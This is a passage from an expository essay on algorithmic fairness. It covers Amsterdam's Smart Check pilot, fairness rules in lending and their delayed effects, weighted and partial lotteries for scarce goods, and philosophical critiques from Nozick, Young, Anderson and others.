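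Ending the pilot did not end the unfairness either. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups as in the pilot. The council's members had always said that the old process discriminated too, and they objected more fundamentally to scoring applicants at all. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias before building a replacement, so it had less excuse for leaving it uncorrected.

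### When people respond to the rule

Applicants who know or guess how a lender decides can change their behaviour. Some changes, such as paying off old debts, make them better borrowers, while others only improve the application. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, give the example of taking out unnecessary credit cards because the bank's model counts them in an applicant's favour.

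A fairness rule can affect whether becoming a reliable borrower is worth the effort. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the lender approves half of each group. It has good data on the first group, so it approves 90% of would-be repayers and 10% of would-be defaulters. Its data on the second group are poor, so it approves 60% and 40%. Becoming a reliable borrower therefore raises the chance of a loan by 80 percentage points in the first group but only 20 in the second. If a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant and becoming reliable costs 400 in time and money, the expected gain exceeds the cost in the first group, where it is 800, but not in the second, where it is 200. The approval rates are equal, but people in the second group have less reason to improve. If fewer of them do so as a result, the lender's next dataset will show a real difference in repayment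 that its own rule helped to create.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that a group's incentive to comply depends only on the gap between its true and false positive rates and on what is at stake. Equalising both rates therefore gives two groups the same incentive, provided the consequences of a decision are also the same for both. Equalising only one rate is not enough. Efthymiou and colleagues cite a finding by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can make incentives less equal between advantaged and disadvantaged applicants.

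Efthymiou and colleagues propose directly limiting the difference in incentives between the two groups. Someone outside the company decides which changes are worth encouraging, and the company chooses the most accurate rule that encourages them about equally in both groups. In tests on a real dataset, the limit reduced accuracy more when the groups differed in their ability to make those changes, which is probably when a regulator would most want the limit.

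When applicants can polish their applications but cannot become better qualified, a parity rule pushes the cut-offs further apart. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that must equalise approval rates or true positive rates after applicants have responded. To comply, the firm substantially lowers the cut-off for African American applicants and raises it for white applicants, including those who did not polish their applications. The model assumes that applicants respond rationally. Real applicants often know little about how a lender scores them, so their response may be weaker or less well aimed.

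### When decisions change later prospects

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that requiring a bank to approve loans at equal rates across groups can lower the average credit score of the group the rule is meant to help. To match the rates, the bank lends to people in that group who are less likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so the group's average falls if enough of the extra borrowers default.

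Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a person's credit score and defaulting removes 100, so a loan raises their expected score only if they are more than two-thirds likely to repay. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects a profit only from applicants who are more than 80% likely to repay. Group X has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 have a 90% chance of repaying and 100 have a 50% chance. Group Y has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. With no fairness constraint, the bank approves 90% of X and 20% of Y. If it must approve both groups at the same rate, it approves 90% of each, because turning away good applicants in the much larger group X would cost it more than lending to risky applicants in Y.

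| Approvals among Y's 100 applicants | Average change in Y's score | Bank's profit from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no fairness rule) | +7.0 | 460 |
| 50 | +8.5 | 445 |
| 60 | +6.0 | 430 |
| 90 (same rate as X) | −1.5 | 385 |

The first 30 extra loans go to people who will probably gain from them, but the next 40 mostly do harm. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain instead, while capping the profit the bank gives up. Here that means 50 approvals, which reduces profit by 3%, compared with 16% for equal rates. But the bank needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower, which is harder to get than an approval rate.

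"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise or lower a group's average credit score. Lending purely for profit never lowers it if the bank is more cautious than the borrower needs to be, as in the example. The two rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

Their model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. They tested it on American credit scores from 2003 with assumed gains and losses, so the result is a warning about what a fairness rule can do, not a measurement of its effect on real borrowers.

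Later research supports the warning but limits how far it applies. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites several studies in which imposing fairness at every round failed to keep outcomes fair over the whole period, or harmed the disadvantaged group. Its own result shows that ignoring fairness can also be a mistake, even for the lender.

The same bank loses 0.05 on average when it lends to an applicant who is 79% likely to repay. If repaying raises the person's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, the bank can expect to earn 0.25 on that loan. If the person defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore brings in about 0.20 later on average, four times the expected loss. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if marginal borrowers become better customers on average, then for any rule that gives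 fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule is at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group once people's scores have changed, and better for at least one of them.

This holds when fairness means reducing refusals in the worst-off group, which never requires refusing more people in the other. If fairness means closing the gap between the groups, the lender may also turn away good customers in the better-off group, and the result then holds only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other. The comparison also starts after scores have changed, so it leaves out the cost of the first round. The two findings are compatible because a small relaxation of the cut-off reaches people who are likely to repay, like the first extra loans in the table, while equal approval rates can require lending to people who are much less likely to repay.

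### What monitoring can repair

A weekly count of flags would have shown early in the pilot that Smart Check was prompting too many investigations, and a higher cut-off would have fixed this. Solving the model again on recent applications can restore parity after the population changes, if the organisation knows who belongs to which group. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that organisations may not have such data. Amsterdam had them, but data protection law stopped it from giving individual records to Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals.

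Monitoring finds only the gaps that someone looks for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Dividing people into smaller groups also makes it harder to tell a real gap from chance.

Retraining cannot easily correct mistakes about people the model never selects. Suppose the bank believes that applicants with short credit histories have a 70% chance of repaying when the true figure is 90%. It refuses them all, so it never sees any of them repay, and retraining on its own loans doesn't correct the error. Lending to a few of them at random would reveal the error. The equivalent for Smart Check would be to investigate randomly chosen applicants whom nobody suspects. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every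 100 such investigations would be of people who had committed no fraud. The city would have to decide whether better data justified investigating them.

Repeated optimisation can also make things worse if the lender tracks the wrong measure. A borrower with a 50% chance of repaying is harder to classify than one with a 10% chance, so a default that lowers someone's chance from 50% to 10% improves the lender's accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a fairer rule can look better after deployment because borrowers have become less creditworthy. A lender that tracked only its errors and approval rates would count this as progress. It would have to follow borrowers' scores to notice the harm, and by then many borrowers would already have defaulted.

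## Injustices that formulas leave out

A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case, has the same approval rate and the same error rates for every group. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, use this case to show that parity criteria only compare people with one another. But some injustices do not depend on how others are treated, such as refusing parole to a prisoner who has met the legal conditions for it.

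The remedy depends on what the prisoner objects to. If the answer was wrong, a better rule would fix it, such as releasing everyone who meets the conditions. If the judge never considered the case, the prisoner needs a different process, even if the old one gives the right answer. A prisoner who thinks nobody should stay in prison because of a forecast objects to the decision itself, however well the judge makes it. Other objections to formal fairness also call for a better model, a different process or a different decision, and several call for more than one.

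### One good and two equal claimants

Two patients are equally ill, have waited equally long and would gain equally from the only available kidney. The outcome is (1, 0) if the first patient gets it and (0, 1) if the second does. The hospital can choose the first patient or toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that in both cases one patient ends up with the kidney and the other without it, yet the coin toss seems fairer.

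The usual welfare functions, including the total, maximin and alpha fairness, give the two policies the same score. They give (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal scores, so the average score over the two results of the toss equals the score of either result. Diamond was criticising a theorem by John Harsanyi, who had derived a weighted sum of utilities from the assumption that society should rank lotteries by their expected score.

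A model can break the tie by scoring people's chances instead of the results. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replace Harsanyi's assumption with two others. If two results are equally good, a lottery that gives them chances of one third and two thirds must be as good as the reverse. And if some people prefer one result while others prefer the other, an even lottery must be better than either result for certain. With some standard conditions, they prove that welfare must then be a quadratic function of expected utilities. One such function for two people is

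W = p + q + pq,

where p and q are the patients' chances of getting the kidney. Choosing the first patient scores 1, a draw with odds of two to one scores 1.22, and the coin toss scores 1.25.

Harsanyi replied that giving moral weight to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies. If the hospital solved the model again after each toss, for instance, it would never hand over the kidney. When the first patient wins, the hospital again has to choose between (1, 0) and a toss, and the toss again scores higher. The hospital has to treat the first toss as binding, so the model needs a record of how the hospital reached its decision, as well as of who gets what.

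Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out and defends the philosopher John Broome's theory of why the toss matters. Someone has a claim to a good when others owe it to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, since it treats equal claims equally. But Broome counts fairness as one good among others, and the benefit of saving a life outweighs fairness here. The coin toss is second best in fairness, because it leaves one claim unmet but gives both patients the same chance.

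Broome extends this to unequal claims. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other 49%, and neither can live without it. A model that maximises expected survivors always chooses the first. Broome finds it implausible that so small a difference should leave the second patient with no chance, and proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. If the survival chances measure the claims, the lottery lowers the expected number of survivors from 0.51 to 0.50.

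The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, restate the objection with survival chances of 99% and 1%. The lottery lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.01 here too, so the expected loss can't explain why it seems so much worse. It must seem worse because, one time in a hundred, the hospital would treat someone who will almost certainly die instead of someone who would almost certainly have lived.

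### Drawing lots in practice

Optimisation problems often have several equally good solutions, and software often picks one without anyone noticing. In *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) describe a school with three free places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only come together. The school can admit the three other children, or the twins and any one of the three. All four solutions are equally good, but two leading solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always return the one without the twins on their default settings, whatever order the applicants are in. A lottery that picks the solution without the twins 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time would give every child a 60% chance.

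Demeulemeester and colleagues propose several ways to find a fair draw without listing every best solution, which can take far too long. One is to put the applicants in random order and go down the list, at each name keeping only the best solutions that include that applicant, if any do. This takes about as long as solving the problem once. It is a little less even than the ideal draw, because if the twins counted as one applicant, they would get in 50% of the time and each of the others 67%. They also warn that a common way of speeding up solvers, discarding solutions that are no better than another, can remove someone's only chance of getting in.

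Near-ties affect many more people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a company with 10 jobs and 25 qualified applicants can fill them in more than 3.2 million equally good ways. If the company always picks the highest scores, and other companies use similar software, the same people are rejected everywhere. Over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, buy hiring tools from the same vendor, according to figures that Jain, Creel and Wilson cite.

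Suppose three employers rank the same 100 applicants identically and each interviews the top 24, so the other 76 get no interviews. Jain, Creel and Wilson propose a partial lottery, which guarantees places to the strongest candidates and draws lots among those near the cut-off. If each employer interviews the top 12 and separately draws the other 12 from the next 24, an average of 67 people get no interview. A partial lottery also answers Brad Hooker's objection that someone with a very weak claim could beat someone with a very strong one.

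They tested the method on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, for an imaginary training programme with room for a quarter of the people. The aim was to select those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and drawing lots for half the places lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points. The loss is small because the predictions are little help in judging who near the cut-off needs help more, which is also the best reason not to treat them as decisive.

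A partial lottery still has a sharp cutoff. In the interview example, the applicant ranked 36th has a 50% chance with each employer and the one ranked 37th has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that in existing designs, a tiny change to a single review can turn a fixed selection into a draw among all the applicants. It proposes a rule under which a person's chance of selection rises gradually with their score.

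A better model can therefore answer most of Broome's complaint, but a chance is worth little to someone who can't use it. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) describe in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* how a health system in Pittsburgh shared out 450 doses of a drug that helped prevent Covid-19. The 10,834 eligible patients had severely weakened immune systems. The 1,800 from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries each in the draw, and the rest had one. State guidelines did not allow the health system to consider race directly.

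Patients from those neighbourhoods won 29% of the doses, compared with 17% in simulations of an equal draw. Black patients won 41 doses, about nine more than an equal draw would have given them. But only three of those 41 patients received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Black winners were less likely to be reached by telephone, more likely to be ineligible by then, and slightly more likely to decline. Overall, 0.4% of eligible Black patients got a dose from this draw, compared with 1.2% of eligible white patients. Changing the odds again would do little for patients who never get the call, or who don't trust an unfamiliar caller offering an unfamiliar drug. Helping them needs a different process, perhaps through their own doctors, though the health system found this impractical at the time.

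### Past wrongs and entitlement

A welfare function scores a distribution by who has what, not by how they came to have it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to judging distributions this way. He argued that people have a right to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from someone who had a right to it. On this view, a distribution is just, however unequal, if everyone has a right to what they hold, and past violations should be rectified.

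Suppose a city has $100,000 to share between two households that each have $50,000 in savings. Years ago the city unlawfully took land worth $60,000 from one of them. Maximin and the Nash solution both give each household $50,000. The household that lost its land can complain that it received less than the city owed it, while its neighbour received a gift.

A modeller can add a constraint that the first household gets at least $60,000. But if the repayment then counts as part of its wealth, maximin gives the remaining $40,000 to the other household, which is now poorer. The first household is repaid but gets no share of the gift. To avoid this, the model has to leave the repayment out of the utilities, so that the households get $80,000 and $20,000.

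This works because everyone knows who took the land and what it was worth. Most historical discrimination left no such record. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a proposal called algorithmic reparation, which would give higher scores to job applicants who are women, trans or non-binary. Its example is an Amazon hiring tool that learned to mark women down because the company had mostly hired men. Adding points to a score is easy, but the applicants who gain may not be the people the company turned away. The law is another obstacle, as it was for separate cut-offs in lending. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues observe in *Fair Enough?* that applying different standards to different groups is exactly what direct discrimination means. Courts and legislatures should decide how much a group is owed, and by whom, before a modeller builds it into a score.

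Nozick's argument is about more than repaying debts. If a society starts with whatever distribution you think fair, and a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, he ends up $250,000 richer and the original distribution no longer holds, although everyone did only what they had a right to do with their money. A government that solved its model again every year to restore that distribution would have to keep undoing free choices.

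A common reply is that people never had an unconditional right to their shares, so the government can tax Chamberlain without wronging anyone. Nozick's argument matters most for optimisation models when the good already belongs to someone. If a living donor offers a kidney to a brother, few people think a model should send it to a stranger who would gain more. The argument is much weaker against a model that allocates public resources, such as places on a welfare programme, because somebody has to distribute those.

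### Explanation, voice and appeal

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in each of two groups. In each group, 2% of the credit files contain somebody else's debts, so the lender wrongly refuses 200 people per group. The error rates are already equal, and changing the fairness criterion won't help these 400 people, because the mistake is in the data that the model takes as given. The applicants are the ones who can spot the mistake, but they need the lender to tell them what it relied on and let them challenge it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons.

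Appeals can also create a gap between groups. If a lender wrongly refuses 200 applicants in each of two groups, and 80% appeal successfully in one group but only 20% in the other, 40 mistakes remain in the first group and 160 in the second. Abolishing appeals would restore parity by making both groups worse off, which is known as levelling down. The lender could instead help people to appeal, or check some refusals itself in the group that appeals less often.

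People also want reasons for a decision when an appeal would not change it. The young patient who learned by accident of the score that ranked her for a liver wanted an explanation of the score as well as a higher place on the list. A modeller could add a penalty for unexplained decisions, but it would only remind people to explain them. Losing a lottery is easier to explain than being refused by the bank that turned down its strongest applicants to equalise precision, because "you lost a fair draw" is short and true.

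Having a say matters before a decision as well as after it. Boston's parents saw their new school timetable only after the computer had finished it. Asking people beforehand can reveal burdens that the model omits, and it gives them some say over a rule they will have to live with. A better model might have produced a timetable that Boston's parents liked more, but it would not have given them a say in it.

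### Who chooses the objective

A model usually optimises the objective of whoever pays for it. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe argue that the usual fairness criteria take the decision-maker's objective for granted and define merit by it. An employer that treats equally profitable workers alike meets these criteria, even if its decisions make society more unequal.

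Suppose an employer can't tell which workers in two groups are more productive and pays everyone $20 an hour. A new model identifies them perfectly, and the employer now pays the more productive half of each group $30 and the other half $10. Both groups have the same average pay and an error rate of zero. Pay inequality has risen within each group, but parity criteria don't measure that.

A welfare function would reflect the change. The Nash objective, the product of the two workers' wages, falls from 400 to 300. But the employer aims for profit, so it has no reason to adopt that function. Kasy and Abebe recommend looking at a system's effect on inequality in general, and at who has the power to choose its objective. The remedy is then to give workers or a regulator a share in that choice.

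Shared control doesn't guarantee justice. Someone still has to organise the vote, as in the food donation project, and a majority can choose an objective that neglects a small group. But a vote at least lets a group bargain, which it can't do if its interests are only a term in someone else's formula.

### Domination and structural injustice

Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that theories of justice pay too much attention to who has what. Power is a relation between people, so a planner can't distribute it the way they would distribute electricity. Elizabeth Anderson similarly holds in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people relate to one another as equals, instead of evening out good and bad luck.

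Two warehouses might use the same scheduling model and give their staff the same hours and pay, but in the first the manager can change any shift an hour before it starts, while in the second the manager needs the worker's agreement. If neither manager changes a shift all year, the workers' utilities are the same, and so are the two warehouses' scores under every welfare function. Workers in the first warehouse still have reason to keep the manager happy, and they can't safely promise to collect a child from school.

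The modeller could add a constraint that fixes every shift two weeks ahead. This would give the workers more security, but the manager could remove it. The workers need a right that the manager can't withdraw, secured through a contract, a union or the law.

Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes an injustice with no obvious wrongdoer. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave a building that its owner is redeveloping. Affordable flats are a long way from work, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and the family faces homelessness even though everyone Sandy has dealt with followed ordinary rules.

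In Iris Marion Young's example, Sandy cannot rent a home because she lacks the deposit. She would still lack it if every landlord in the city chose tenants with a model that had equal approval rates across groups, and a lottery among applicants who could pay the deposit wouldn't help her either. Her complaint is about the system in which landlords decide, so making any one of their decisions fairer would not resolve it. A model of the whole housing market could estimate how many people deposits shut out, which would be useful evidence for changing the law. But no single landlord could act on that estimate without taking a risk that competitors avoid. Young concludes that the people who take part in such a system share a responsibility to change it together.

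### The same gap from different causes

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes the errors that modellers make when they separate a decision from its surroundings. They may leave out people who affect the result, or assume that a tool fair in one place will be fair in another. They may also treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness, overlook how people will react to the tool, or assume that the answer must involve technology.

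A model that covers more of the decision process can correct some of these injustices. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a defendant's computed risk score tended to judge black defendants as riskier than the score indicated, and white defendants as less risky. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in each group who would not reoffend, and judges then raise this to 25% in one group and lower it to 15% in the other. The final decisions now have a 10-point gap between the groups, which a court will miss if it tests only the tool.

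Fazelpour and Lipton compare most work on algorithmic fairness to ideal theory in political philosophy, which begins with a picture of a perfectly just society. Researchers imagine a fair world, choose a statistic that would be equal across groups there, and adjust the model until it is equal in the real world. Anderson's criticism of colour-blind policy shows the risk of this approach. Race might make no difference to anyone's prospects in a just society, but ignoring race now wouldn't necessarily bring that society closer.

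Suppose two employers each hire 30% of the applicants from one group and 10% from another. At the first, a manager throws away applications from certain postcodes. At the second, everyone takes the same relevant test, but the school that most of the second group attended has had no maths teacher for years. A parity constraint corrects both 20-point gaps the same way. The first employer needs to stop the manager. The second could hire people who aren't ready for the job, train them, or help to pay for a teacher, but it is unclear how much of this the employer owes the applicants when the school authority has failed them.

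Fazelpour and Lipton prefer a non-ideal approach, following Anderson and the economist Amartya Sen. This means starting from an actual complaint, looking for its cause, and then asking who can and should change it. An ideal such as equal hiring rates becomes a hypothesis about what would help, and can be revised if it doesn't. Optimisation can help compare the effects of new cut-offs, training and teaching within the same budget, but it can't determine whose budget that should be.

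The second employer also shows the difference between formal and substantive equality of opportunity. It provides formal equality because it gives everyone the same test and doesn't explicitly discriminate against anybody. Substantive equality would also require some remedy for what happened at school. Green applies this distinction to algorithms and recommends identifying the inequality and the reforms that could reduce it before asking whether an algorithm can help. Regoli and colleagues likewise call a demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society has decided which groups to protect and which disadvantages are unjust.

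Green's method suits a government better than a company. Voters can argue about how far a court or school system should go to correct past disadvantages. A private firm may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to make that judgment, and it isn't obvious that people should want a bank to decide which social hierarchies to reform. For most firms, it is more realistic for the law to set the aim.

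### Whether to make the decision at all

Suppose a court set prison terms using a tool that predicted crimes perfectly. The tool would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, but someone could still spend years in prison for a crime they hadn't yet committed. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. Anyone who agrees will reject this use of the tool, however well it scores on fairness measures.

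Opponents of risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system cited the impossibility theorems in a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, arguing that no technical method could reconcile the conflicting fairness criteria. But the theorems also apply to judges, so this argument would count against them as well as the tool. It works better as an argument against basing bail decisions on risk at all.

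That is harder to avoid before a trial than at sentencing. A court has to release or detain the defendant until the trial, and unless it treats everyone charged with the same offence alike, it will probably consider who might flee or hurt someone. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, like Green, would have courts respond to a high-risk finding with support. Jain, Creel and Wilson reject lotteries for criminal justice because defendants aren't competing for a scarce good, and each has a right to a decision based on the facts of their case.

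Sometimes people object that nobody should have had to choose who got a dose. The Pittsburgh health system began drawing lots in December 2021, when it had 450 doses. New supplies arrived about every two weeks, and by late February the system had enough to stop the draws. A fairer draw in December would have helped some patients at the expense of others, while more doses helped everyone who wanted one.

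### The case for writing the rule down

A formula can help people who object to a shortage. In the storm example, the power company has 11 crew-hours, and the model shows what a twelfth would add. If the company maximises the total, the extra hour reconnects 300 homes. Under maximin it reconnects about 55 in each district, or 164 altogether. Critics can compare those figures with the cost of another crew, which they couldn't do if a manager had divided the hours by instinct.

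Written rules are also easier to investigate than human decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that human discrimination is hard to prove because people can conceal their reasons, or not know them. An investigator can examine an algorithm's objective and training data, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes, but cannot rerun a manager's interview with only the candidate's name changed.

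Measurement can reveal injustice even if it can't certify that a decision is fair. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues argue this in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), and add that formalising a decision forces people to state aims they might otherwise leave vague. Researchers discovered that hospital software underrated Black patients' needs when they compared patients with the same score. If doctors had been choosing patients by judgement, the same inequality in care could have affected their choices, but there would have been no scores to compare.

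People who oppose formulas also need to consider what would replace them. Judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own past decisions about similar ones. Jain, Creel and Wilson reject the idea that this inconsistency could serve as a natural lottery, because social biases make marginalised groups more likely to receive the bad decisions. The Pittsburgh health system rejected both first come, first served and referral by doctors because it expected each to widen existing disparities. After Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, its caseworkers continued to make the decisions, and they had biases of their own.

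*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's predictions. Their simulation suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime, which they defined to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities. Nobody can know what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The result is still strong evidence that unaided judgement can be both harsher and less effective than a formula. It doesn't answer Harcourt's objection, which would apply to forecasts by judges as well as by algorithms.

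Most of these advantages depend on access. The Amsterdam journalists could analyse Smart Check because city staff agreed to run their tests and return the totals. The outside reviewer in the Meta settlement worked from figures the company supplied. If an organisation keeps its objective secret and discards its records, the people it refuses may know no more about its formula than about a manager's private opinion.
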